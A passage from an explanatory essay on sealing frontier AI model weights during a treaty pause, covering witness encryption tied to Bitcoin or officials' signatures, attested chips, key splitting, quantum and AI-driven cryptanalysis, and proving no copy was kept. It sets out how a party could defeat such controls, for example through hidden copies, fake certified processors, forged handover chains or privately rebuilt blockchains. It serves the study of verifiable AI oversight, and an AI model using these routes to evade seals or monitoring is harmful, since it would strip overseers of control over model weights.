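To open the seal early, A would have to make the missing blocks itself, faster than all the world's miners combined, who were computing about 6.6 billion billion hashes a second in August 2017. A secret chip is much less of a threat here than to a time-lock puzzle, because it would have to outperform a whole industry instead of one computer. An attacker would also give up the bitcoin its machines could have earned by mining honestly, though a government might think a frontier model was worth more.

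The statement must specify how difficult the blocks have to be, or a long chain of easy ones would be quick to make. This brings back some of the guesswork of time-lock puzzles. If the statement requires a fixed amount of work, the seal opens early when mining grows faster than expected, late when mining shrinks, and possibly never if people abandon Bitcoin.

In 2018, sealing a key with Bitcoin required multilinear maps, so nobody could use the method. Tse and colleagues now list it among the applications of witness encryption. Unlike a drand seal, a Bitcoin seal would not depend on a group of servers that could collude to open it early or shut down the service, but its release date would be much less exact.

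### Locking a key to a signature

Most end terms depend on what people have decided or found, not on theorems or the length of a chain. A computer can check a decision or finding only if somebody signs a statement about it.

Plain witness encryption does not guarantee that a key stays secret until a signature is issued. Its definition guarantees secrecy only when the statement used for encryption is false. A valid signature is a number that satisfies an equation, and it exists before anyone has calculated it, so the statement "a valid signature by the treaty body on this sentence exists" is true from the first day.

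Garg and colleagues got around this by using a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. The encryptor chooses a random rule that turns the signature into a single bit, then encrypts the message twice, once to "the signature exists and its bit is 0" and once to "the signature exists and its bit is 1". One of these statements must be false, so the copy encrypted to it reveals nothing. An attacker who can read the other copy has in effect learned the bit. By repeating this with different rules, the attacker could work out the whole signature and so forge it.

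*Signature-based Witness Encryption with Compact Ciphertext* (Avitabile, Döttling and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that takes much less computation when the condition depends only on signatures. Suppose A wants any four of seven officials to be able to release its data key by signing the sentence "A and B may open their models under Article 9". A splits the key into seven Shamir shares, any four of which recover it. It then locks each share the way *tlock* locks a key to a drand round, but uses the sentence instead of the round number and a different official's public key instead of the League's. When an official signs the sentence, anyone can use the signature to unlock that official's share.

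The officials don't have to store anything for A or create a key together. Avitabile and colleagues note that the officials may not even know that anyone has encrypted a message to their signatures. That keeps their job simple, but it could be dangerous in a pause, because an official who signed the sentence during a rehearsal would permanently release a share. The sentence should therefore be unique to the agreement and say plainly what signing it does.

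Madathil, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Cryptographic Oracle-Based Conditional Payments*, built a similar system for payments that depend on real events, such as a settlement that goes through when a court has ruled. They tested it with a threshold of four signers out of seven and 1,024 possible outcomes, far more than a pause agreement would have. The computation took less than 25 seconds, and the parties exchanged less than 2.3 megabytes.

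### Votes, safety findings and a rival's conduct

With these tools, A and B can try to write their end terms in a form that a computer can check.

The condition **"the treaty body has voted to end the pause"** becomes "at least four of these seven keys have signed this sentence". The signatures show that somebody used four of the keys. They don't show that a meeting took place, that the members voted freely, or that nobody stole a key. If the treaty body votes to end the pause but its members refuse to sign, the weights stay sealed.

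The keys must also exist when A makes the seal, and officials will change over three years. With general witness encryption, A could allow for this by accepting any signers who can show an unbroken series of signed handovers from the original officials. But former officials who kept their old keys could later sign a second series of handovers to people of their choice. A computer given only the second series cannot detect that it is unofficial.

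The condition **"evaluators have found the model safe"** could mean an evaluator's signature, which has the same weaknesses as the vote. Alternatively, A could encrypt its key to an apparently more objective test, such as "this program gives the model with this hash a score of at least 95%". But producing the witness requires running the model, which nobody can do while it is sealed unless they already have the weights. If A runs the test before sealing, the witness exists from the start and the condition is useless.

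Even if somebody could run a test, a pass would not prove that the model has the property being tested. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluations to be at an early stage and warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify.

A and B could instead tie the seals to a theorem about making AI safe in general, since researchers can work on that without the sealed models. Decryption would then depend on the finding itself, because a false certificate would not work. But the theorem would be about a mathematical description of AI, which could leave out whatever makes real systems dangerous. Any input that the proof-checking program accepts also counts as a witness, so a bug in the program could let someone open the seal without a valid proof. The timing would also be unpredictable. Hair and Sahai's experience suggests that AI models permitted during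 the pause could prove such a theorem far sooner than expected, but it is also possible that nobody ever would.

A's key might be released only if B has also kept its model sealed, but no witness can show directly that a breach never happened. Inspectors could instead sign a statement every month for three years that they had found no breach at B, and A's key could require all 36 statements. The signatures would prove only that the inspectors reported no breach, and B could still have a hidden copy. One missing statement, perhaps because of a strike or a lost signing key, would also lock A out of its own model.

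One version of this condition needs no inspector. B publishes the hash of its data key on the first day, and A encrypts its own data key to the statement "someone has a key with this hash". If B's key becomes public, A can use it as the witness and open its own model the same day. This would protect A against an open breach or a leak at B, but not against B secretly opening its seal, which is the breach A has most reason to fear.

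### Chips that check before they decrypt

The locks described so far have no control over what happens after they release the key. Once A has it, A can do anything with the model. A secure processor can hold the key itself and release only the results of approved work. The process might go as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each processor a private key that is never supposed to leave it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
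2. When the processor starts, it hashes the software it has loaded. It signs the hash together with a fresh random number from whoever holds the data key. This signed report is an attestation, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old one.
3. The keyholder checks that the processor is on an agreed list, that the hash matches approved software, and that the oversight body has signed an authorisation.
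4. The keyholder encrypts the data key with that processor's public key. The processor decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs only the approved program.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a protected area on a chip, such as Nvidia's Confidential Computing, could run only code that both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. This would solve the problem of testing a sealed model, because evaluators could run their tests there for a week and get the scores, and A would have no plaintext copy of the weights at the end. The processor's signature on the scores could then serve as the witness for a release, although it would not show that the tests were good.

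It would also allow partial releases. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss licences that let a chip do a fixed amount of computation before it needs another licence. The licence can arrive on a physical medium, so this works even for chips without a network connection. In an emergency, the oversight body could license enough computation for A's model to deal with a particular cyberattack, but not enough for months of AI research. In the model-locking proposal, by contrast, the developer can use the model freely on its own authorised chips.

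The list of processors is a weak point. If it names particular chips, they may fail over three years, so the parties need spares. If it allows any chip with the manufacturer's certificate, the manufacturer or its government could certify a fake processor that reveals the data key. B is unlikely to accept that risk if the manufacturer is in A's country. Someone with physical access to a processor may also be able to extract its keys, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

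Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure module in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest licensing through firmware updates as a faster option, but a determined owner can alter firmware more easily than hardware.

### Combining rules with "and" and "or"

A and B can use more than one kind of lock by splitting A's data key K into two strings. The split uses XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Suppose K is 1011. A picks a random string K1, say 0110, and calculates K2 = K XOR K1, which is 1101. Anyone with both strings can recover the key, because 0110 XOR 1101 is 1011. Either string alone is random and reveals nothing about K.

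If A locks K1 to a drand round three years away and gives K2 to a committee, the model can't be opened before that date or without the committee's consent. Putting one lock inside the other, as in the previous section, has the same effect, but separate parts let the committee replace its shares or set new conditions for K2 without changing the time lock.

For an "or", A locks the whole of K twice, under two different rules. Whoever satisfies either rule gets the key.

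| Rule | How A builds it | Opens too early if | Never opens if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and consent | K1 locked to the date, K2 with the committee | Both locks fail | Either lock is lost, or the committee refuses |
| Date or finding | K locked to the date and again to the evaluators' signatures | Either lock fails | Both locks are lost |

Suppose each lock has a 5% chance of opening too early and, separately, a 5% chance of becoming impossible to open. If the locks fail independently, "and" reduces the risk of early opening to 0.25% but raises the risk of losing the model to 9.75%. "Or" does the reverse. With a third lock of the same kind, A can reduce both risks from 5% to about 0.7% by building an "and" rule for each of the three pairs, so that any two locks open the model.

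A and B can build most of their agreement from these two operations alone. A splits K into K1 and K2 and gives K2 to a committee of seven, any five of whom can release it. A locks K1 twice, once to the date and once to the evaluators' signatures on the safety finding. The model then opens after three years or after the finding, whichever comes first, but only if five committee members release K2. For emergencies, A also locks all of K under a second rule that lets six of the seven members release it at any time.

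If different evaluators certify different things, A should lock each share to a particular laboratory and the particular sentence it must certify. For example, laboratory X might have to certify the safety method and laboratory Y the security of the building. Locking the shares this way guards against the "mix-and-match" attack that Madathil and colleagues describe on an earlier kind of Bitcoin contract. A payment was supposed to go through only if one witness confirmed event 1 and another confirmed event 2, but the recipient could also collect it if the witnesses confirmed each other's events instead.

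### Why silence cannot open a seal

The parties may also want the rule "open after 90 days unless B objects". No combination of "and" and "or" can produce this rule, because with those operations extra information can only help someone decrypt. Garg and colleagues make the same point about secret sharing, where any group that includes enough people to recover the secret must also be able to recover it. If B signs an objection, A can leave it out when decrypting, and the calculation is then the same as if B had never objected.

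Somebody therefore has to turn the absence of an objection into something A can get only after the 90 days are over. The simplest solution is a registrar, or a group of them, that collects objections and signs "no objection arrived by 1 June" if none did. The registrars have to be active on that day, and they could lie. An attacker could also cut B's connection to them just before the deadline. If B has to sign a statement that it does not object, B can block the release by doing nothing, so the rule becomes "open only if B consents".

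A public ledger could replace the registrars. B would post its objection on the blockchain, and A's key would require a complete chain that runs to 30 days past the deadline and contains no objection. If B objects, the real chain is useless to A. But A could privately build a different chain that starts from the block just before the objection and omits the objection. If B objected on the last day, A would need to do about a month's worth of the whole network's mining. With a tenth of the network's computing power, that would take about ten months, and the late chain would still work because nothing in it proves when A built it. On a Bitcoin-style ledger, an objection might only delay a determined government.

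Some ledgers rely on signatures from a group of validators instead of mining. Enough of those validators could sign a false history at any time and at almost no cost, so they would in effect be the registrars.

### Extending a seal and taking it back

Extending the pause raises a similar problem. Once a key is locked to a drand round, a blockchain or a treaty body's signature, the parties can't undo the lock with a new agreement, just as they can't take back a puzzle that A has already copied. They can only try to prevent the event that would release the key. They may be able to prevent a signature, but they can hardly keep a date from arriving.

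An extendable seal therefore needs a part of the key that A does not have in any form, which is K2 in the XOR method. When the three years are over, K1 becomes public, and the extension then depends entirely on the committee. The committee can restore the time lock without decrypting the weights or putting K2 together. Each member encrypts their own share to a drand round two years later and erases the original. If any five of seven shares recover K2, at least three members have to erase their originals so that the remaining four are too few to open the seal early. But nobody can prove that those three members kept no copies.

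A processor that holds the key can also extend a seal by accepting a signed command to wait longer or to delete the key. This works only if the processor holds the only copy of the key and executes the command.

Dominique Unruh's *Revocable Quantum Timed-Release Encryption* (2014) shows how the recipient of a time-locked message could, in theory, return it before it opens and prove that they can no longer read it. This is impossible with ordinary data, because the recipient could keep a copy. Unruh's method relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Roughly, the sender encodes the secret in a set of quantum particles and puts the instructions for measuring them in a time-lock puzzle. Anyone who measures the particles without the instructions is likely to disturb them. If the recipient returns the particles before solving the puzzle, the sender can check that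 they are undisturbed. A recipient who solves the puzzle later no longer has the particles to measure.

If B made such a lock for A's model, the two could agree in month 30 to extend the pause. A could return the particles to prove that it had given up the old seal, and B would then make a new lock with a later date. A could refuse to return them, and the old seal would then open on time, but B would at least know about the refusal in advance. With an ordinary puzzle, A could keep a copy without B knowing.

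The particles would also have to survive undisturbed for years, and nobody has built a quantum memory that could preserve them that long. Researchers are still extending the underlying technique, called certified deletion, to other kinds of encryption, as in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026). Certified deletion could prove only that A had given up a particular quantum ciphertext, and it would not affect a copy of the weights on an ordinary disk.

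## How long the mathematics behind a seal can be trusted

Time-lock puzzles, clock networks and witness encryption keep a data key secret only while certain mathematical problems stay hard. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers rely on them because many people have looked for shortcuts and failed. In 2026, researchers also began using AI models to look for shortcuts, with some success.

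### What each lock depends on

The squaring puzzle fails if someone factors n or finds a way to split the squarings among many processors. *Time-Lock Puzzles from Lattices*, by Agrawal, Malavolta and Zhang, reviews the alternatives. Some puzzles replace remainders mod n with class groups or other groups of unknown size, but quantum attacks exist for all of these. Others use obfuscation, and the few obfuscation schemes that might resist quantum computers rest on assumptions that researchers don't yet understand well.

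There is also a folklore construction that uses witness encryption. A picks a slow calculation, such as a long chain of hashes, and encrypts its data key to the statement "someone has a short, valid proof of this chain's result". A doesn't have to run the chain itself, so the construction would turn the idea behind a VDF into a seal. But the construction needs extractable witness encryption, and Agrawal and colleagues cite evidence that this may not exist in general.

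| Part of the seal | What has to stay hard | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher on the weights, 256-bit key | Finding the key faster than by guessing | Strong |
| Squaring puzzle | Factoring n, and speeding up squaring with more processors | Fails |
| drand, or officials' signatures | Recovering a secret s from the curve points G and sG | Fails |
| Witness encryption of Tse and colleagues | Problems on an elliptic curve and a lattice, and attacking a hash function | Fails, because of the curve |
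| Puzzle of Agrawal and colleagues | A lattice problem, and speeding up a chosen slow function | Probably strong |
| Committee with Shamir shares | Nothing, for the split itself | Unaffected |

Splitting a key into shares is secure without relying on a hard mathematical problem, but delivering the shares may rely on one. If they are sent over the internet under public-key encryption, anyone who records the traffic can read them once that encryption is broken. Sending the shares by courier avoids this risk.

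A can also remove one assumption with no drawback. To stop thieves from reading the file on release day, A can encrypt the data key with a key of its own before sealing it. Because A is both sender and receiver, an ordinary 256-bit secret key does this as well as a public key and leaves no public-key mathematics to attack.

### Copies that nobody can upgrade

When researchers find a weakness in the encryption that protects web traffic, companies can switch to another method, which keeps later traffic safe but leaves old traffic exposed. The US signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), warned on 2 December that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Much of that information will be out of date by the time they can read it.

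A sealed model faces the same risk as the recorded traffic. If someone finds a flaw in month 12, whoever stores A's encrypted file can wrap it in a new layer without opening it. But the new layer doesn't protect copies made in month 1, and A had the file before anyone else did. A and B therefore have to start with a method that will withstand every attack anyone devises before the sealed period ends.

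A mathematical break also ends a delay more abruptly than a faster chip does. An FPGA 18 times as fast as expected shortens a three-year delay to about 60 days, but someone who can factor n can compute the key in milliseconds at any point during the delay.

The parties can upgrade only what A has never held. A committee can move its shares to better protection at any time, as long as nobody has copied them. Secure processors are harder to upgrade. The NSA points out that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys and code on which a chip's other protections rely) can be difficult to update during a device's lifetime. Attestation depends on both. If someone learned to forge the manufacturer's signature in year two, they could use a fake processor to request the data key. The keyholder would have to stop trusting every chip of that design, and the agreement might allow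 A to run its model only on those chips.

### Shor's and Grover's algorithms

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large, reliable quantum computer could factor numbers quickly and solve the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography (每日天使, 2026, *人类最强加密防线被破解？*). His algorithm looks for a repeating cycle.

The toy puzzle with n = 253 shows how this works. The powers of 2 mod 253 return to 1 after 110 steps. Halfway there, 2^55 is 208, and the square of 208 is 1 mod 253. It follows that 208² − 1, which is 207 × 209, is a multiple of 253. Neither 207 nor 209 is a multiple of 253 by itself, so each must share a factor with it. The shared factors are 23 and 11, the secret primes. (If the halfway value turns out to be useless, the attacker starts again with a number other than 2.)

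The cycle also gives the answer without the repeated squaring. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024, and the powers of 2 modulo 253 repeat every 110 steps. Dividing 1,024 by 110 leaves a remainder of 34, so the answer is 2^34 mod 253, which is 71.

Finding the cycle's length is the hard part, because for a 2,048-bit n the cycle is far too long to step through. A quantum computer can put a huge number of exponents into one combined state and calculate all the corresponding powers together. Reading that state directly would give just one random power, so Shor added a step in which the contributions from wrong cycle lengths cancel out and those from the right one add up. An ordinary computer can then work out the length from the result.

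The same method would break drand. The League's public key is P = sG, and the sum aG + bP stays the same if a rises by s while b falls by 1. A quantum computer that found this repetition would reveal s, which is enough to decrypt everything locked to the network at once.

Nobody has such a machine. According to 每日天使, today's quantum computers have on the order of a thousand quantum bits and make far too many errors for a calculation of this length. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US has nevertheless moved its deadline for federal agencies to switch to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030, and that Google has set its own for 2029. A three-year seal made in December 2026 would open in December 2029.

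Ciphers with long keys are much safer, because they have no cycle for Shor's algorithm to find. The best known general quantum attack on them is Lov Grover's search algorithm, which finds one right answer among N possibilities in roughly √N steps. For a 256-bit key, that means 2^128 steps, which would take about 10^22 years at a billion steps a second. A million machines, each searching a millionth of the keys, would finish only a thousand times sooner.

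A 128-bit key would be a poor choice for a seal. At the same speed, one machine would need about 580 years to find it, but a million machines would need seven months.

### What AI models found in July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Neither affected any production system.

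An attack that Anthropic says Claude found significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. Claude needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme.

The other attack concerns AES, the cipher that A would most likely use on its weights. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often test it with some rounds left out. The model improved an attack on a seven-round version of AES-128, making it 200 to 1,000 times as fast as earlier human work, according to Human Progress' *ai model finds new flaws in weakened encryption*. The full AES-128 has ten rounds and AES-256 has 14. Nobody has found a thousandfold speedup against the full cipher, and even that would weaken a 256-bit key only as much as shortening it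 by about ten bits.

Some of these results are easier to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK attack, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and see whether it recovers keys. The AES speedup is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. A and B would have the same difficulty if a third party warned them only that their seal had weakened, not that it had opened.

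### The lattice papers

Most post-quantum encryption uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical lattice problem, learning with errors (LWE), is to solve a long list of linear equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. NIST's standards ML-KEM, for encryption, and ML-DSA, for signatures, use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern allows shorter keys and faster arithmetic than unstructured lattices do.

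On 30 November Anthropic released four papers totaling 541 pages, with 132 main theorems, all found by an internal Claude model and checked by computer. The main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern in structured lattices. It runs in time of about n^(log n) multiplied by a polynomial in k, where n is the size of each structured component and k is the number of components.

For a fixed k, this running time grows much more slowly than the exponential running time of earlier attacks. If n goes from 256 to 1,024, n^(log n) rises from 2^64 to 2^100, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^1024. These figures show only the growth, and a real attack takes vastly more computation because of k. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security by raising k while n stays at 256.

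Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an independent group of 21 academic and industry cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need much less computation but are also hopeless in practice. CIRG nevertheless expects researchers to improve the new attack soon, though it is unclear whether their improvements will ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It is also unknown whether the bad term in the formula is fundamental. Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), thinks the practical effect might depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce the computation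 that a large k requires.

Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Its other papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards all this as meaningful evidence for their security. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks came out of OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

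A claimed quantum attack on LWE also caused alarm in April 2024, but its author conceded that the main claim did not hold, as *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) records. Such a mistake is much less likely in the 2026 papers because a computer has checked the proofs.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, since hurried changes of keys or algorithms are riskier than the attack. That is sensible for a website, which can switch later, but a seal has to be right from the start, so Aaronson's view is more useful here. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls asking why the standards didn't use unstructured lattices and accept the larger keys. Engineers care about key size because a browser exchanges keys constantly, but A locks only one data key, once. With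 FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that uses unstructured lattices, the locked key takes up about 20 kilobytes instead of one or two, a negligible increase for a two-terabyte file.

### The December warnings

In an advisory of 2 December, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day. The NSA and two other US government bodies also said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

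On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography now used on the internet. The flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are not an immediate threat to the public, and are unrelated to the lattice papers, which Otto had linked to the NSA's advisory three days earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

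The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so there is no public evidence that RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography has failed. But A and B could not rule out that the weaknesses affect a squaring puzzle or a drand seal. The statement reassures only users of NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If they had sealed a model in November with one of the affected algorithms, they could not move the sealed copies to those standards.

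### Puzzles that might survive a quantum computer

The new standards can protect a key, but they have no built-in delay. Cryptographers have therefore tried to build sequential computations from lattices.

In 2023, Lai and Malavolta proposed a calculation meant to be slow even for a solver with many processors. The solver starts with a list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by a fixed public matrix, writes the result in binary and repeats this T times. It then proves that it did the calculation by repeatedly folding the two halves into one, using random multipliers. The folding makes the numbers grow, so the verifier has to accept solutions with entries much larger than 0 and 1. Lai and Malavolta assumed that finding even a solution with these larger entries takes about T steps in sequence.

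Peikert and Tang's *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work* shows that finding a loose solution doesn't require T sequential steps. Their attack, which needs no quantum computer, divides the problem into halves and works on the pieces in parallel, so the number of sequential steps grows only with the logarithm of T. They also broke an almost identical variant of the proof of sequential work in a number of steps that grows with the square of the logarithm. If T is 2^55, or 36 quadrillion, the logarithm is 55 and its square is about 3,000, though both figures leave out factors that depend on the size of the matrix.

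Peikert and Tang found other solutions that the verifier would accept, but they did not find a faster way to compute the honest chain. Lai and Malavolta's design could not have sealed a model anyway, because it proves that someone did the work and does not hide a message. Still, as with MinRoot, a new assumption about sequential work failed soon after specialists examined it.

Agrawal and colleagues avoid new assumptions of this kind. Their puzzle works with any function whose repetitions must be computed one after another, so A could choose a well-tested hash function. A encodes a small program that applies the function T times, counts the steps and then outputs the data key. The solver can run the encoded program but can't see its contents.

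The security proof uses a second program, which stores the data key masked with the result of the T steps and removes the mask at the end. Both programs give the same output, and the encoding makes them indistinguishable. Anyone who could get the key early from the first program could therefore get it early from the second, which would require computing the T steps faster than the function allows.

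Making the puzzle has to be much quicker than solving it, and Agrawal and colleagues offer two versions:

- **With preprocessing**, somebody first does a public computation of about T steps. After that, anyone can make a puzzle in time proportional to log T.
- **Without preprocessing**, the maker does everything, in time proportional to √T. The maker prepares a block of √T steps, and each block outputs the encoded input for the next.

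A squaring puzzle designed to last three years on a chip that takes 2 nanoseconds per squaring has T ≈ 4.7 × 10^16 steps, so log T is about 55 and √T is about 217 million. Both figures leave out factors that depend on the security level and could be large. In the second version, the size of the puzzle also grows with √T. If each of the 217 million units took up a megabyte, the puzzle would fill 217 terabytes, about a hundred times the size of the model.

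The preprocessing uses no secrets, so nobody has to erase anything, and every later puzzle can reuse it. But A and B would have to start it years before the pause unless they can split the work among processors.

The guaranteed delay is also much shorter than the real one. The proof guarantees only the time needed to run the bare function T times, but an honest solver has to run each step inside the encoding, which is much slower. If the encoding makes each step 1,000 times slower, a puzzle that takes an honest solver three years is guaranteed to hold for only about 26 hours.

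The puzzle also depends on a recent variant of LWE in which the scheme publishes an encryption of its own secret key. The evidence that mainstream unstructured lattice problems are hard may not apply to this variant.

For a large AI developer, the older puzzle made from linked chains of hashes may be the better choice. Making the puzzle takes as much work as solving it, but a developer with 1,096 processors running in parallel could make a three-year puzzle in a day. The puzzle uses only hashing and ordinary encryption, and nobody knows a quantum shortcut through a chain of hashes. It still has the other faults of time-lock puzzles, including their dependence on guesses about hardware.

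### Combining different kinds of mathematics

CIRG encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. A can build one for a seal by splitting the data key into K1 and K2 with XOR, as before, and locking each with a different scheme.

Suppose each method has a 5% chance of failing within three years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But if there is also a 5% chance of a single discovery that defeats both, the total risk is about 5.2%, and the second method adds almost no protection. A squaring puzzle combined with a drand seal has this weakness, since Shor's algorithm defeats both. Either would be better combined with a lock that uses unstructured lattices, and better still with a committee whose shares are delivered by hand.

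The cipher on the weights needs the same attention, because someone who broke it could read the weights without opening any of the locks on the data key. A can encrypt the weights twice, with AES-256 and then with an unrelated cipher such as ChaCha20, under separate keys. The second encryption takes about another half hour and adds 32 bytes of key.

Layers also leave time to respond if someone announces a break. If K1 is broken in month 12, K2 still protects the model, and a committee that holds K2 could add a new lock to its part, but it would not know to do so if the break were kept secret.

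### When the attackers are later models

Confidence in a cipher or a hard problem comes from years of failed attacks by people. It is hard to infer from those failures how well either would withstand attacks by AI models. Aaronson describes the present as a time when "decades of mathematical research happen in weeks". Anthropic's July results and the December statement were 130 days apart, and a three-year seal would have to last more than eight times as long.

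A pause might slow the mathematical discoveries that could open a seal, but it would not stop them. Developers could still use the models that the agreement permits, and countries outside it could train stronger ones. A seal that such a discovery could open is therefore safer while the pause is working well than if somebody is secretly building better models.

A may also have worked out the attack before the pause. It could spend a month using its best model to look for flaws in the method the parties are about to adopt. The model would then be sealed, but A could keep its findings, which might fit on a few pages. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold cryptographic findings that they have shared with the US government but not the public. If A were one of them and B were Chinese, B would have good reason to distrust any method A suggested.

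One remedy is for each side to choose a sealing method and for both models to use both methods. Each model's data key would be in two parts, one sealed under A's method and the other under B's. A could then open its model early only if it knew of a flaw in B's method. B would need comparable expertise to choose well, since A might know of a flaw that B had missed.

The parties could also test the methods openly. CIRG urges AI companies to report which systems they attacked, what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Before sealing anything, A and B could have their strongest models attack the candidate methods for several weeks. Failed attacks would be good evidence that those models can't break the methods, and weaker evidence that their successors can't.

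A proof remains good evidence of security for longer than a record of failed attacks does. Some theorems in the lattice papers show that anyone who could solve one unstructured problem could also solve another that researchers consider hard. A stronger AI model cannot invalidate such a theorem, though it might solve both problems.

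## Proving what was sealed and that no copy was kept

However strong the mathematics, a seal does nothing for B if A locked up the wrong file or kept another copy. Before the pause begins, A has to convince B of three things:

- The encrypted file holds the model that A declared.
- The locked data key opens that file.
- No plaintext copy of the weights remains.

B should care about the first two checks because a failure is a sign of a hidden copy. B would be happy if A sealed random numbers and destroyed its real model, but A would do that only by mistake. A developer that deliberately seals junk has almost certainly kept the real model somewhere. If B adds the outer lock, A wants the checks too, since B could make a lock that never opens.

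### Does the file hold the model?

A can start by publishing the hash of its unencrypted weights, preferably months before the pause, so that it can't swap in another file later. But B also needs evidence that these are the weights A has been using.

Inspectors can get this evidence on site. They bring new questions, watch the model answer them, and compare the answers with those A's public service gave earlier. The same machines then hash the weights, encrypt them and hash the result. The machines are the weak point because software written by A could run one file and encrypt another. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a chip's protected area to ensure that the weights under evaluation are the ones A used in deployment or training, but then B has to trust the chip.

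A zero-knowledge proof could replace some of this trust. It would convince B that the weights behind the published commitment give a particular answer to a particular question, without revealing anything else. Most of a model's work is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights, and these multiplications can be checked quickly without redoing them.

Suppose the rows of the table are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input is (5, 6). The output is 5 × (1, 2) + 6 × (3, 4) = (23, 34). B picks a random number, say 10, and turns each pair into a single number by adding ten times the second entry to the first. The rows become 21 and 43, and the output becomes 363, which equals 5 × 21 + 6 × 43. If A had claimed (23, 35), B would have got 373, which doesn't match. A has to commit to the output before it learns the random number, so it can't prepare a false output that passes. In a zero-knowledge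 version, A does these sums on hidden values and B never sees the weights.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applied a check of this kind to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Proving a single matrix multiplication took 57 hours. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved every layer of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens (word fragments) in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them.

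Anthropic's FlashProve does hide them. Solberg reports that it works on a 400-billion-parameter model and proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100, in batches of 24 requests. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's cost at 71 to 93 times the cost of having the model read the same text. That would be expensive for a public service, but B needs only a few hundred answers. At this speed, 300 questions of 1,024 tokens would take about 46 minutes. Each proof normally covers one token of the answer, which is enough for a multiple-choice question.

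Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's most likely next token differs from the original's at 7% to 14% of positions. A would have to seal the whole-number version or prove that it had converted the original correctly. Testing the declared model also cannot reveal a better one that A never declared.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs much less computation. A commits to every intermediate result of a calculation, and B checks a few random paths from the output back to the input. The test takes milliseconds and catches a substantially different model, but it reveals part of A's model to B.

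### Does the key open the file?

Rivest and colleagues warned that even a correctly shared key might decrypt only meaningless data. They added that the sender could in principle prove properties of a hidden message without revealing it, but that this would be difficult.

Boneh and Naor solved part of the problem in *Timed Commitments* (2000), which they designed to help two parties who distrust each other sign a contract. Each party locks its signature in a time-lock puzzle and immediately proves that anyone who does the squarings will recover the signature. If one party walks away, the other can do the squarings to recover the missing signature.

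As a rough example, the puzzle with n = 253 starts from 2, and eight squarings modulo n give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36 and 31.

1. A publishes the last number, 31, and masks its message with the numbers just before it, writing 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Going backwards, 36, 236 and 81 give 001, so the message 101 becomes 100.
2. A also publishes the results after one, two, four and eight squarings, which are 4, 16, 9 and 31.
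3. For each neighbouring pair on this list, A proves in zero knowledge that the power that turns 2 into the first number also turns the first number into the second. For example, 2^4 is 16, and 16^4 is 9 mod 253.

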